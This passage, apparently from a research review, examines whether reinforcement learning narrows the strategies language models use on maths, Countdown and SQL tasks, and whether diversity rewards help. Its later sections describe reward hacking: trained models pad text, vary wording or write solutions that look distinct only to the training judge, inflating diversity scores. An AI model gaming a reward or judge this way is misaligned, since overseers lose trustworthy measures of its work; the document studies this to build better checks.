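Testing this would require the version of a large model from just before reinforcement learning, along with hundreds or thousands of attempts at problems that this version almost never solves. Developers seldom release that version of their best models, so outside researchers can't make the comparison. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning has given the largest models strategies that their base models lacked, or how many problems the base models could solve that the trained models can't.

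## Does training remove strategies from problems a model still solves?

Pass@k can't show whether a model has lost strategies, because one working strategy is enough to solve a problem. To detect such a loss, researchers have to compare the correct solutions to each problem before and after training.

They also have to allow for accuracy. A trained model usually produces more correct solutions, which gives a rare strategy more chances to appear. Strategy coverage, or cov@N, avoids this problem by fixing the number of correct solutions at N. If a model has M correct solutions to a problem, and nᵢ of them belong to strategy cluster i, Lee and colleagues estimate coverage as

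cov@N = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)].

Each term is the chance that a random N of the M solutions include cluster i.

Suppose 20 of a model's 64 rollouts for the cube-tower problem are correct before training, ten by the bijection and ten by casework. After training, 60 are correct, 57 by the bijection and three by casework. The success rate has tripled, but cov@16 has fallen from 2 to 1.61.

### Coverage before and after GRPO

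Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models with plain GRPO for 100 steps on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench and coverage on 150 MATH problems that each have several workable strategies.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| 3B, after GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| 7B, base | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
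| 7B, after GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |

Both models solved more problems within 32 attempts after training, but used fewer strategies per 16 correct solutions. The researchers replicated the drop for the 3B model. Three training runs averaged 1.71 strategies, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and a 200-step run ended at 1.45. The drop for the 7B model is less certain because it is smaller and comes from a single run.

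The researchers kept only problems that every version of the 3B model, including the base model, solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts. This makes the comparison fair, but because the base model already solved each problem at least a quarter of the time, the result provides little evidence about harder problems.

The result also depends on an LLM judge. Base models tend to write less regular solutions, so a judge could count one strategy as several. The second judge, Claude, also found a fall for the 3B model, but a test without a judge would be more convincing.

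### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, by Qiancheng Zhou and Ruizhe Li, provides such a test using Countdown puzzles. One puzzle asks for 24 from the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9. Two of its solutions are

- 4 × 7 − 9 + 5
- 4 × 9 − 7 − 5.

A program lists all the solutions and sorts them into families by their first number and operation. Both of these solutions belong to the family that opens with "4 ×". Other families for this puzzle open with "7 ×", "5 −" and "9 −". The average puzzle has about 2.5 families.

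Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. They also tested public checkpoints (saved copies) from someone else's GRPO run, which started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Each checkpoint attempted each puzzle 320 times. Solution coverage is the share of all listed solutions that the model found.

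| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 18.9% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 28.3% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

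In the PPO run, coverage more than tripled by step 50, then fell by two-thirds by step 275, ending slightly above the base model's. Pass@1 rose between five- and sixfold during the fall. Zhou and Li emphasise this fall, which looks as large as possible because they measure it from the peak. Someone comparing only the base model with the final one would see no narrowing.

The base model is a poor starting point for a different reason. Fewer than 3% of its outputs had a valid format, and it averaged less than one correct answer per puzzle in 320 attempts, too few to show a wide range of solutions even if it was capable of one. The early rise in range probably reflects the model learning to give usable answers. A shortage of correct answers can't explain the later fall, because the range shrank while correct answers per puzzle rose from about 16 at step 50 to about 91 at step 275.

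Some of the fall in average coverage comes from puzzles the model stopped solving, so Zhou and Li looked at the 58 puzzles it solved at both steps. On these, pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7%, and coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. So training narrowed the range of solutions the model found for puzzles it could still solve, at least after step 50.

The size of the effect may be specific to this setup. The PPO run used one rollout per puzzle and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, both of which probably make narrowing more likely.

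### Starting a solution and completing it

A model can stop using a family because it no longer starts it, or because it starts it and then fails. Zhou and Li separate the two:

P(solve through a family) = P(start the family) × P(complete it once started).

They first took valid solutions written by a program and measured each token's probability under an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, the log-probability fell by 4.50 per token before the first operation and by 0.28 per token afterwards, a 16-fold difference. The difference was 11-fold in the GRPO run.

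Those ratios exaggerate the contrast, because the opening has only about two tokens and the rest of the solution has about eleven. In total, the log-probability fell by 8.5 in the opening and 3.1 in the rest, so the opening still accounts for nearly three-quarters of the change.

Some of the later fall in the openings' log-probability may reflect more rigid phrasing rather than a change in the choice of numbers. With four numbers and four operations there are at most 16 openings, so a model choosing evenly among them would give each a log-probability of −2.8. The early GRPO checkpoint averaged −6.8 per token of the opening, so it evidently gave a low probability to the program's way of writing a solution.

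In the more direct test, the researchers restated a puzzle, added the opening of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. At step 275 of the PPO run, this raised the rate of correct solutions in the chosen family from 1.8% to 21.2%.

Much of that twelvefold rise came from getting the model to solve the puzzle at all with the restated prompt. Without the opening, this prompt led to a correct solution of any kind only 6.0% of the time, far below the model's usual 28.5%. With the opening, the figure was 26.1%. In the GRPO run, where the prompt worked normally, supplying the opening raised completion only from 10.4% to 18.8%.

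Comparing checkpoints avoids this difficulty because both receive the same opening. Completion rose from 11.3% at step 50 to 21.2% at step 275 in the PPO run, and from 13.1% to 18.8% between the early and late GRPO checkpoints. The models became better at completing families even though they started fewer of them.

The clearest cases are 28 families that the PPO model started in at least 5% of attempts at step 50 and never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, the late model completed them 52.9% of the time, and the early model 47.5%. The late model had stopped using these solutions but could still carry them out. But in a larger set of 276 families that it never started, the late model completed the solution correctly only 8.7% of the time when given the opening.

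### Why training would drop a solution that works

When two solutions both work, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, as the update formula from Yao and colleagues shows. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the common solution becomes even more common.

Suppose a model solves a puzzle with one family of strategies in 30% of attempts, with another in 10%, and fails in the remaining 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so every correct solution has an advantage of 0.6. Multiplying that advantage by how often each family appears gives a push of 0.18 for the common family and 0.06 for the rare one. Both become more likely as failures become less likely, but the common one gains faster, and the ratio between them grows.

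*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how this could also make a language model fail on problems it used to solve. In the paper's simplified model, training favours the strategies that work on the most similar training problems. If a new problem needs a different strategy, the language model may stop solving it, even though it can still carry out that strategy.

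### Reopening the unused solutions

If the model has mainly stopped starting certain solutions, changing how it begins should bring some of them back. Zhou and Li tried several methods on the final PPO checkpoint, with 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles:

| Method | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
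| Average some later layers with their step-50 versions | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 checkpoint | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging the layers was the best option for a single model because it didn't reduce accuracy. Mixing in the older checkpoint recovered more solutions but lost much of the accuracy that training had added. Asking for a different method did little. In Jangra and Muresan's programming study, a similar request roughly doubled Gemma's variety, but their prompt showed the model its earlier programs, and Gemma is about ten times larger.

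Another test spread the attempts evenly over all the openings that could lead to a solution. This made no difference at step 50 but raised coverage by 7.7 percentage points at step 275, which fits the idea that choosing an opening became the obstacle during training. To use this method in practice, a program would already need to have solved the puzzle to know which openings to try.

### Database queries and other checkable tasks

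Programs can also identify different solutions in tasks more practical than Countdown. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It defined each query's strategy by the query's structure, so a query that joins two tables counts as different from one that contains another query.

On BIRD, a collection of questions about real databases, GRPO and three methods meant to preserve variety or improve pass@k kept 34% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies. These figures cover questions for which the base model had at least two strategies in 128 attempts. The true loss is smaller than they suggest, because even the base model would miss some strategies if sampled again. A strategy that occurs on average once in 128 attempts has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 128.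 But this can't explain the whole loss, because another training method kept 62%.

The same experiment shows that pass@k is a poor measure of strategic variety. MaxRL, one of the three methods, solved 73.7% of the questions within 128 attempts, almost the same as the 74.8% for Moussa and colleagues' method. But MaxRL produced an average of 6.2 distinct correct strategies per question, compared with 9.1 for their method. These counts depend on fairly fine differences in structure, and a database expert might treat some of the strategies as the same.

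Losing alternatives can matter to users when a question is ambiguous. "Employees of a department" could mean current employees or everyone who ever worked there. On a test of questions with two valid readings, the base model's 128 attempts covered both readings 37.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% after GRPO.

d'Aliberti and colleagues used five kinds of task in which a program checks each answer and identifies which valid solution it is. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem differ. For Qwen2.5-3B, this fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, covering the five tasks and three reinforcement learning algorithms. Only two of the tasks, Countdown and solving linear equations, involve different routes to the same result. In the others, such as colouring the points of a network, the solutions are simply different answers.

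Seven recent commercial and open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were also very repetitive on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every network correctly in one set of 128 problems, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. It is unclear how much of this repetition came from reinforcement learning.

### Evidence from ordinary mathematics

No program can list every solution to a typical mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in each solution as a stand-in for its opening. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on six collections of problems, with 64 attempts per problem. The variety of first calculations fell from the equivalent of about 2.9 equally common ones to 2.1 for the 7B model, and from about 3.3 to 2.0 for the 14B model. Pass@64 hardly changed for either model.

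One example of such a fall comes from a problem about how many cookies Henry baked last year. He wants to bake twice as many this year, but bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5 and has 110 left. The 7B base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions: 110 + 5 = 115, then 115 − 15 = 100, then 100 / 2 = 50. The trained model never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up an equation such as (2x + 15) − 5 = 110.

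The trained 7B model could often still finish solutions that it no longer started. When Zhou and Li gave it a first calculation that the base model had used but the trained model had not, it reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500. These problems leave much more to do after the first calculation than Countdown problems do, so a high completion rate is more impressive. But the model may not have continued with the base model's strategy, even when it reached a correct answer.

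Cheng and colleagues compared whole solutions instead. They had a language model describe the strategy in each of 16 responses per question from Qwen3-14B, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Across 240 questions from six collections, including programming, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the fall, 0.38 to 0.78). They compared equal numbers of responses with an identifiable strategy before and after training, but they included incorrect responses, so some of the lost strategies may have been bad ones.

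In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model also used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since a rare strategy often won't appear in 16 responses. Chance is a less likely explanation for one programming question about finding patterns that occur close together. All 16 base model responses compared pairs of occurrences directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it needs to check. A model can therefore use fewer strategies overall after training and still adopt one that it had rarely or never used.

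### Training that kept more variety

Imitation kept far more solutions than reinforcement learning did on Countdown. Zhou and Li trained the instruction-tuned 3B model on puzzles with four worked solutions each. It found 70.9% of all solutions to the test puzzles, compared with 26.8% for the late GRPO checkpoint, but had a lower pass@1 (33.3% compared with 42.9%). The share of solutions found rose from 47.1% with one worked solution per training puzzle to 76.6% with eight.

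They also suggest that training in stages can avoid the loss of variety. Their example is OLMo-3 7B, an open model that learned first from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse responses, and finally from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pass@1 rose from 44.7% after the first stage to 61.3% after the last, while the variety of first calculations barely changed. But OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in its data and much else, so the comparison doesn't show that training in stages preserved the variety.

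Two controlled tests suggest the opposite. When Zhou and Li continued training their imitation model with GRPO, its output became highly predictable again. They report token entropy for this test, which doesn't measure how many solutions were lost. Moussa and colleagues counted strategies directly. They trained a model on a varied collection of correct queries and then applied GRPO. It ended with 3.0 strategies per question, the same as a model trained with GRPO but without the extra stage.

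Moussa and colleagues retained more strategies by continuing to show the model the varied queries throughout reinforcement learning. Before training, they had the base model search for correct queries of different kinds and saved one of each kind. During training, a small part of every update made these saved queries more probable. The resulting model was somewhat less accurate on the first attempt than the one trained in two stages (52.5% compared with 56.9%), but it had three times as many strategies.

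d'Aliberti and colleagues collected their examples during training instead. The first time a model found a new solution, they saved it, and later updates practised all the saved solutions to a problem equally. Both accuracy and variety improved, on average, for models of three sizes. Neither method adds a reward for variety, though researchers have tried that too. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes a model trained to favour rare strategies, which *Rewarding the Rare* compares with an instruction-tuned baseline on 20 AIME problems. It covered more human methods on four and the same number on the other 16.

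### Are first moves strategies?

The Countdown families don't match strategies very well. The solutions 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 are in the same family, but one subtracts 4 from 28 and the other subtracts 12 from 36. The solution 7 × (9 − 5) − 4 is in a different family from the first, even though it also subtracts 4 from 28. Its family also depends on notation, and would change if it were written as (9 − 5) × 7 − 4.

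The narrowing doesn't depend on how the solutions are grouped. Zhou and Li grouped them in six ways, including by the last operation and by the full sequence of operations, and coverage fell by 53% to 68% each time. The PPO model therefore very likely lost real variety in its calculations. But different calculations may not be different strategies, and Lee and colleagues' judge would probably merge many of them.

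First calculations in ordinary mathematics have the same weakness. In the cube-tower problem, a bijection solution could begin with 9! or with the 36 ways to place two red cubes, and a casework solution could begin with any of the three colours. A model that settled on one order would show less variety in its first calculations without losing a strategy. In the cookie problem, by contrast, most readers would probably count working backwards and setting up an equation as two strategies. People could sort a sample of the correct solutions by strategy and check how often solutions with different first calculations also use different strategies.

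## Does a diversity measure survive being used as a reward?

If reinforcement learning narrows the strategies a model uses, rewarding variety is an obvious remedy. Researchers have built such rewards from word counts, embeddings, classifiers and LLM judges. But a measure that works on a model's ordinary output may stop working once the model is trained to score higher on it, because training changes the output being measured.

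### How training finds a measure's mistakes

Suppose a judge's only mistake is to count a solution as a new strategy whenever it opens by renaming every quantity in the problem. If 2% of a model's solutions open that way, a test on ordinary output will find very few errors. But if the judge supplies a reward, those solutions earn a bonus and become more common. Once they make up half the output, the same judge is wrong about half of it.

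Training favours whatever raises the reward, and a new layout is usually easier to produce than a new strategy because the model can keep a method it already carries out reliably. Raising the reward with new layouts instead of new strategies is an example of what machine-learning researchers call reward hacking.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a word-based diversity reward. They measured a rollout's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other rollout for the problem, and multiplied this by the reward for a correct answer. The model often added text in another language or remarks about how hard the problem was, which are easy ways to produce unusual word sequences. Its average pass@1 on four sets of competition problems was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% after plain GRPO.

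### Higher scores with fewer strategies

Reward hacking can also produce solutions that look normal. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with two published methods for preserving variety, DQO and DIVER. DQO uses the log-determinant to reward a group of rollouts for having dissimilar embeddings. DIVER gives each correct rollout a bonus. Its text version uses the average of 1 − BLEU between that rollout and the others, and its equation version uses the share of the rollout's equations that no other rollout contains.

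The table shows cov@16, the expected number of strategies among 16 correct solutions, after 100 steps of training. GPT-5.2 was the judge.

| Training | 3B, main run | 3B, mean of three runs | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Plain GRPO | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, text version | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equation version | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

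Every method ended with fewer strategies than the base model. In the main 3B run, DQO and the equation version of DIVER kept slightly more strategies than plain GRPO, but no method did at 7B. The 3B advantage is probably noise, because over three runs only the equation version stayed ahead, and its lead of 0.05 was smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.1. When Claude counted the strategies from the main run, none of the three methods beat GRPO.

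After 200 steps, DQO kept more variety than GRPO, with 1.59 strategies compared with 1.45. This may be partly because DQO had learned less, since its pass@1 was only 25.9%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

DIVER did succeed at raising its own scores, which went up between steps 25 and 100. To find out where the rise in text diversity came from, Lee and colleagues separated pairs of solutions that share a strategy from pairs that don't:

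text diversity = a × w + (1 − a) × b,

where a is the share of pairs with the same strategy, w is the average distance within those pairs, and b is the average distance between solutions with different strategies. Here is an invented example of how the score can rise while strategies disappear:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with the same strategy (a) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average distance, same strategy (w) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
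| Average distance, different strategies (b) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Text diversity | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The change of 0.10 has three parts, each calculated with the average of the before and after values. More variation within strategies adds 0.65 × 0.15 = 0.0975. More distance between strategies adds 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175. The increase in the share of pairs with the same strategy subtracts 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015.

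For DIVER, 80.6% of the gain came from greater variation between solutions with the same strategy, so most of the gain didn't come from new strategies. But this figure doesn't show that same-strategy pairs changed faster than other pairs. When a model uses fewer than two strategies per 16 solutions, most pairs share a strategy anyway. For example, if 60 of 64 solutions use one strategy and four use another, 88% of pairs share a strategy. Looser wording in every solution would then produce a figure around 80% or 90%.

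The result for equations is easier to interpret because Lee and colleagues held the mix of strategies fixed. They compared sets of four solutions that all used one strategy with sets that had two solutions from each of two strategies. Equation diversity rose sharply in the single-strategy sets and stayed roughly level in the mixed ones. The model had apparently learned to write more varied equations for the same strategy.

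### When the judge gives the reward

Since an LLM judge is much better than word counts at recognising strategies in ordinary output, Lee and colleagues next tried rewarding its verdicts directly. GPT-5.2 would have been too expensive to run throughout training, so they used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. It sorted the correct rollouts for each problem into strategy clusters, and each correct rollout earned a bonus that depended on n, the size of its cluster. They tried three formulas:

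- Square root: 1/√n.
- Square root with a prior: √((1 + α)/(n + α)), with α = 2. This softens the penalty for large clusters, since eight rollouts are a small sample of what a model can do.
- Linear: 1/n.

With the square-root formula, a correct rollout earns a bonus of 1 if it is alone in its cluster and 0.35 if it shares the cluster with seven others. The next table shows the total bonus for eight correct rollouts.

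| How the judge groups them | Square root | Square root with a prior | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 2.83 | 4.38 | 1 |
| Seven and one | 3.65 | 5.04 | 2 |
| Four and four | 4.00 | 5.66 | 2 |
| Eight separate clusters | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The linear total equals the number of clusters, while the other two formulas also give a higher reward when solutions are spread evenly across clusters. Under all three, wrongly splitting one strategy into two clusters raises the reward as much as adding a different strategy does.

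The researchers trained the 3B model with each formula and measured cov@16 twice, using the training judge and GPT-5.2 as a held-out judge, which had no part in the reward:

| Training | Held-out judge (GPT-5.2) | Training judge (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Plain GRPO | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Square root | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Square root with a prior | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Linear | 1.49 | 1.71 |

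With the square-root reward, coverage fell 18% according to the training judge and 38% according to the held-out judge. The held-out judge counted more strategies than the training judge in the two models that had never trained on the Qwen judge's verdicts, and fewer in all three that had. This reversal appeared within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that look distinct only to the training judge.

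The reversal is good evidence for that, but even by the training judge's count, which the rewards were meant to raise, the square-root and linear rewards did no better than plain GRPO, and the third was ahead by only 0.09. So it is unclear how much of the extra loss came from exploiting the judge and how much from adding bonuses to correct rollouts at all. A control run that gave bonuses of the same sizes to randomly chosen correct rollouts could settle this.

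The problem did not show up in accuracy. Pass@1 was between 29.4% and 29.7% for the three judge-trained models, compared with 27.8% for GRPO. A developer who tracked only accuracy and the training judge would have seen slightly better accuracy and about as many strategies as with GRPO.

### Methods that reward rare or distinct strategies

Other researchers report better results from rewards based on clusters. In *Rewarding the Rare*, the judge is a larger model from the same family as the one in training, such as Qwen2.5-72B for a 7B model. It groups all eight rollouts, correct or not, and the training program multiplies each rollout's GRPO advantage by

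1 / (cluster size)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is 1 and four of eight rollouts are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A correct rollout in a cluster of four gets +0.25, and one alone in its cluster gets +1. Failures are weighted the same way, so a lone failure gets −1 and one in a cluster of four gets −0.25. The method therefore favours rare strategies that work and discourages rare ones that fail. If all eight rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero and the weights have no effect, so the method wouldn't directly prevent a model from losing strategies on problems it always solves.

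Pass@k for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, averaged over k from 1 to 64, rose to 16.0% from 13.1% for the instruction-tuned model before training, whereas plain GRPO lowered it to 11.6%. On medical cases, the gain over plain GRPO was much smaller, from 56.0% to 56.4%.

In the previous section's comparison with human methods on 20 AIME problems, people matched the solutions to the methods, so the results don't depend on the training judge. The trained model did better on four of the problems. On one of these, a geometry problem, it used all five known methods in 32 attempts, while the instruction-tuned model used two. But the comparison leaves out plain GRPO. It also gives the models equal numbers of attempts rather than comparing equal numbers of correct solutions, which favours the more accurate model.

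Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward sets of rollouts instead of individual ones. A set's score is

average reward × (number of distinct strategy clusters / number of rollouts in the set).

The program forms many small sets from the rollouts for one problem and scores each set by multiplying a measure of success by a measure of diversity. A set of varied failures therefore scores zero, and a set of identical successes scores much less than a set of varied successes. The program then subtracts the average score from each set's score, and a rollout's advantage is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it.

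A wrong rollout can still earn a positive advantage. Suppose three rollouts are correct and share a strategy, while a fourth tries another strategy and fails. The set of three that contains only correct rollouts scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, and the other three sets each score 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The failed rollout gets an advantage of +0.028 and each correct one gets −0.009. Orney and colleagues intend this, since a promising strategy may fail several times before it works. But it also means that a rollout can be rewarded for looking different to the judge without solving the problem.

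They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and report gains in pass@k of up to 20% on their test sets. The base model overtook plain GRPO at as few as 32 attempts. During training, the number of strategies among correct rollouts kept rising with Poly-EPO, while with GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. But the judge that counted these strategies, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also supplied Poly-EPO's reward. Given Lee and colleagues' results, that count can't show whether the new clusters are real strategies.

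Two other checks didn't use the judge. Rollouts from the Poly-EPO model diverged earlier in the text than those from the GRPO model, and their final answers were more varied, while the most common answer was no less accurate. Both results are consistent with a wider choice of strategies, but they could also occur without one. Two solutions that use the same strategy diverge at the first word if one opens with "First" and the other with "Let", and final answers can vary because the model makes different mistakes.

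One test of Poly-EPO used polynomials and a measure of variety that was hard to game. The model had to give any pair (x, y) that satisfied an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7, and each different pair counted as a strategy. On this task and one about multiplying large numbers, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. The polynomial result shows that the method can maintain variety when the measure is unambiguous. But (1, 11) and (2, 17) both come from choosing x and calculating y, so most people would call them two answers from one strategy.

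Li and colleagues use a trained classifier instead of a general-purpose judge. Their method, DARLING, multiplies a response's quality by its diversity, which depends on how many of the other responses the classifier labels as different from it. In mathematics, DARLING's average pass@128 was 7.6 percentage points above GRPO's for a 4B model and 10.2 points above for a 14B model. Pass@1 was also higher, by 3.5 and 1.9 points. Li and colleagues measure variety in mathematics by pass@k, so these results don't show how many strategies the models used.

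On writing tasks, an 8B Llama model trained with DARLING produced 5.49 distinct outputs out of ten, as measured by NoveltyBench, compared with 2.08 after GRPO and 5.28 before training. But the classifier used in DARLING's training and the one used by NoveltyBench were trained on the same labels, so they may make the same mistakes.

Such a mistake could occur when a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and doesn't want the reasoning. Before training, a 70B Llama model's four answers to this prompt were all "Amazon". After DARLING, they were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several sentences of reasons. Three shops are more useful than one, but Li and colleagues also describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ. If the classifier also labels them as distinct, the model can easily earn the diversity reward by adding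 reasons the user didn't request.

### Methods that don't use strategy clusters

*SetPO* measures diversity using distances between embeddings. It calculates a group of rollouts' diversity score with and without one rollout, and the difference is the contribution of that rollout. It then multiplies the contribution by a chosen weight and adds the result to the rollout's advantage. If three rollouts have similarities of 0.9 to one another and 0.5 to a fourth, the fourth contributes +0.11 and each of the others contributes −0.04.

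For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average pass@1 on six collections from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated the solutions to AIME problems as more varied on a 1-to-5 scale.

The Countdown puzzles provide a more concrete check, because a program can count different correct answers. With seven rollouts per puzzle in training, GRPO produced at least two correct answers for 351 puzzles and *SetPO* did so for 415. On those puzzles, the average number of different answers rose from 2.3 to 3.5. The count doesn't depend on the embeddings that supplied the reward, but it treats reordered sums as different answers, so surface variation can still raise it. Merging reordered expressions and counting again would show how much of the gain remains. The comparison also doesn't hold the number of correct rollouts constant.

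Fu and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that a training method can lead to more strategies than plain GRPO. Their method, VEPO, does this without measuring strategies during training. It adds a push towards each correct rollout, roughly in proportion to its negative log-probability. If one correct solution has a log-probability of −200 and another −400, the second gets about twice the push. Wrong rollouts get no such push, so varied mistakes don't add to it.

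A solution can be improbable because of its wording or length, so VEPO would not necessarily affect strategies. Fu and colleagues tested this on 441 problems that both the VEPO and GRPO models had solved at least eight times. For each problem, they drew eight correct solutions from each model and clustered them with embeddings. VEPO averaged 2.68 strategies and GRPO 2.31 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.24 to 0.50). The difference was 0.31 with another embedding model and 0.34 when they matched solutions by length.

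This design avoids several of the earlier problems because it holds the number of correct solutions fixed and the clustering had no role in training. In a blind check, the reasoning was sound in 93.0% of VEPO's correct solutions and 92.5% of GRPO's, so the extra clusters probably don't come from lucky guesses.

The main weakness is that VEPO favours unlikely text, and unlikely wording could make embeddings differ even when the strategy is the same. People had checked the clusters against labelled pairs, but even with an acceptable overall error rate, the clustering could wrongly separate solutions that share a strategy more often for VEPO than for GRPO. Fu and colleagues also don't compare VEPO with the model before training, so VEPO may have added strategies or only lost fewer than GRPO did.

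### Do the results conflict?

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, mostly because they measured different things:

| Study | What training rewarded | How the researchers assessed variety | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Text, equations, embeddings or a judge's clusters | A held-out judge | Base model and GRPO |
| *Rewarding the Rare* | Rare clusters, according to a larger model | People, on 20 problems | Instruction-tuned model |
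| Orney and colleagues | Distinct clusters, according to a 4B judge | The same judge | GRPO |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics | A classifier's verdicts | Pass@k | GRPO |
| *SetPO* | Distance between embeddings | Gemini's ratings and distinct Countdown answers | GRPO |
| Fu and colleagues | Improbable correct solutions | Separate embedding clusters | GRPO |

Better pass@k can come with fewer strategies, even within one study. Lee and colleagues' linear judge reward gave a pass@32 of 66.2%, compared with 64.4% for GRPO, but the held-out judge found fewer strategies. This may be because a reward for variety helps a model find its first success on more problems. In Orney and colleagues' runs, both methods that rewarded variety found at least one correct rollout for more training problems than GRPO did. A model can then use a single strategy for each problem and still solve more problems.

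A method can keep more strategies than GRPO but still have fewer than the base model, as the equation version of DIVER did at 3B. So Fu and colleagues' gain over GRPO is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that every method they tried lost strategies.

The reward formula may explain part of the difference. Orney and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that added a bonus for belonging to a small cluster, using the same judge as Poly-EPO. The number of strategies stayed about the same, and pass@k was much worse than with Poly-EPO. Lee and colleagues also added their judge's bonus to the reward for correctness, and it hardly raised the judge's own count. Their negative result may apply mainly to added bonuses, not to every way of using a judge.

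Even small details of the update can affect diversity. When Li and colleagues used their classifier with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the 8B model gave 3.35 distinct outputs on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 without the division.

Judge strength is harder to assess. Lee and colleagues' 35B judge was much larger than the 3B model it trained, yet training still produced outputs on which the judge disagreed with GPT-5.2. The 4B judge in *Poly-EPO* was the same size as the model in training, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to fool. The judges' instructions also differed. Lee and colleagues told theirs to merge doubtful cases, and *Rewarding the Rare* required completely distinct overall strategies for solutions to count as different. Orney and colleagues asked their judge to consider both high-level and low-level reasoning, which gives a model more ways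 to appear different. No one has compared these judges and instructions using the same model, data and reward formula.

### What would show a real gain?

The cheapest useful check is to have a held-out judge from another developer count strategies in the models for which success was reported. Lee and colleagues' clustering cost only a few dollars per model, a trivial amount compared with training. The researchers should count at several points during training, since a growing gap between the held-out judge's counts and those of the judge used for the reward is an early sign of reward hacking.

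Two judges can share a weakness, so people should also label solutions from the trained model without knowing which model produced them. Labels from before training aren't enough, because the trained model may produce kinds of solution that were rare or absent then. The comparison should include the base model and plain GRPO, use equal numbers of correct solutions to the same problems, and cover several training runs.

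Another test is to have a separate model rewrite every solution in the same plain style before counting strategies. If the extra clusters disappear, they probably came from differences in presentation. People would need to check a sample of the rewrites, since the rewriting model could mistakenly merge two strategies.

Researchers could also change a problem so that its most common strategy stops working. In the cube-tower problem, the simple bijection fails if the child leaves out two cubes instead of one, but casework still works. A model that kept both strategies should solve more of these altered problems than an equally accurate model that only learned to describe the bijection in many ways.
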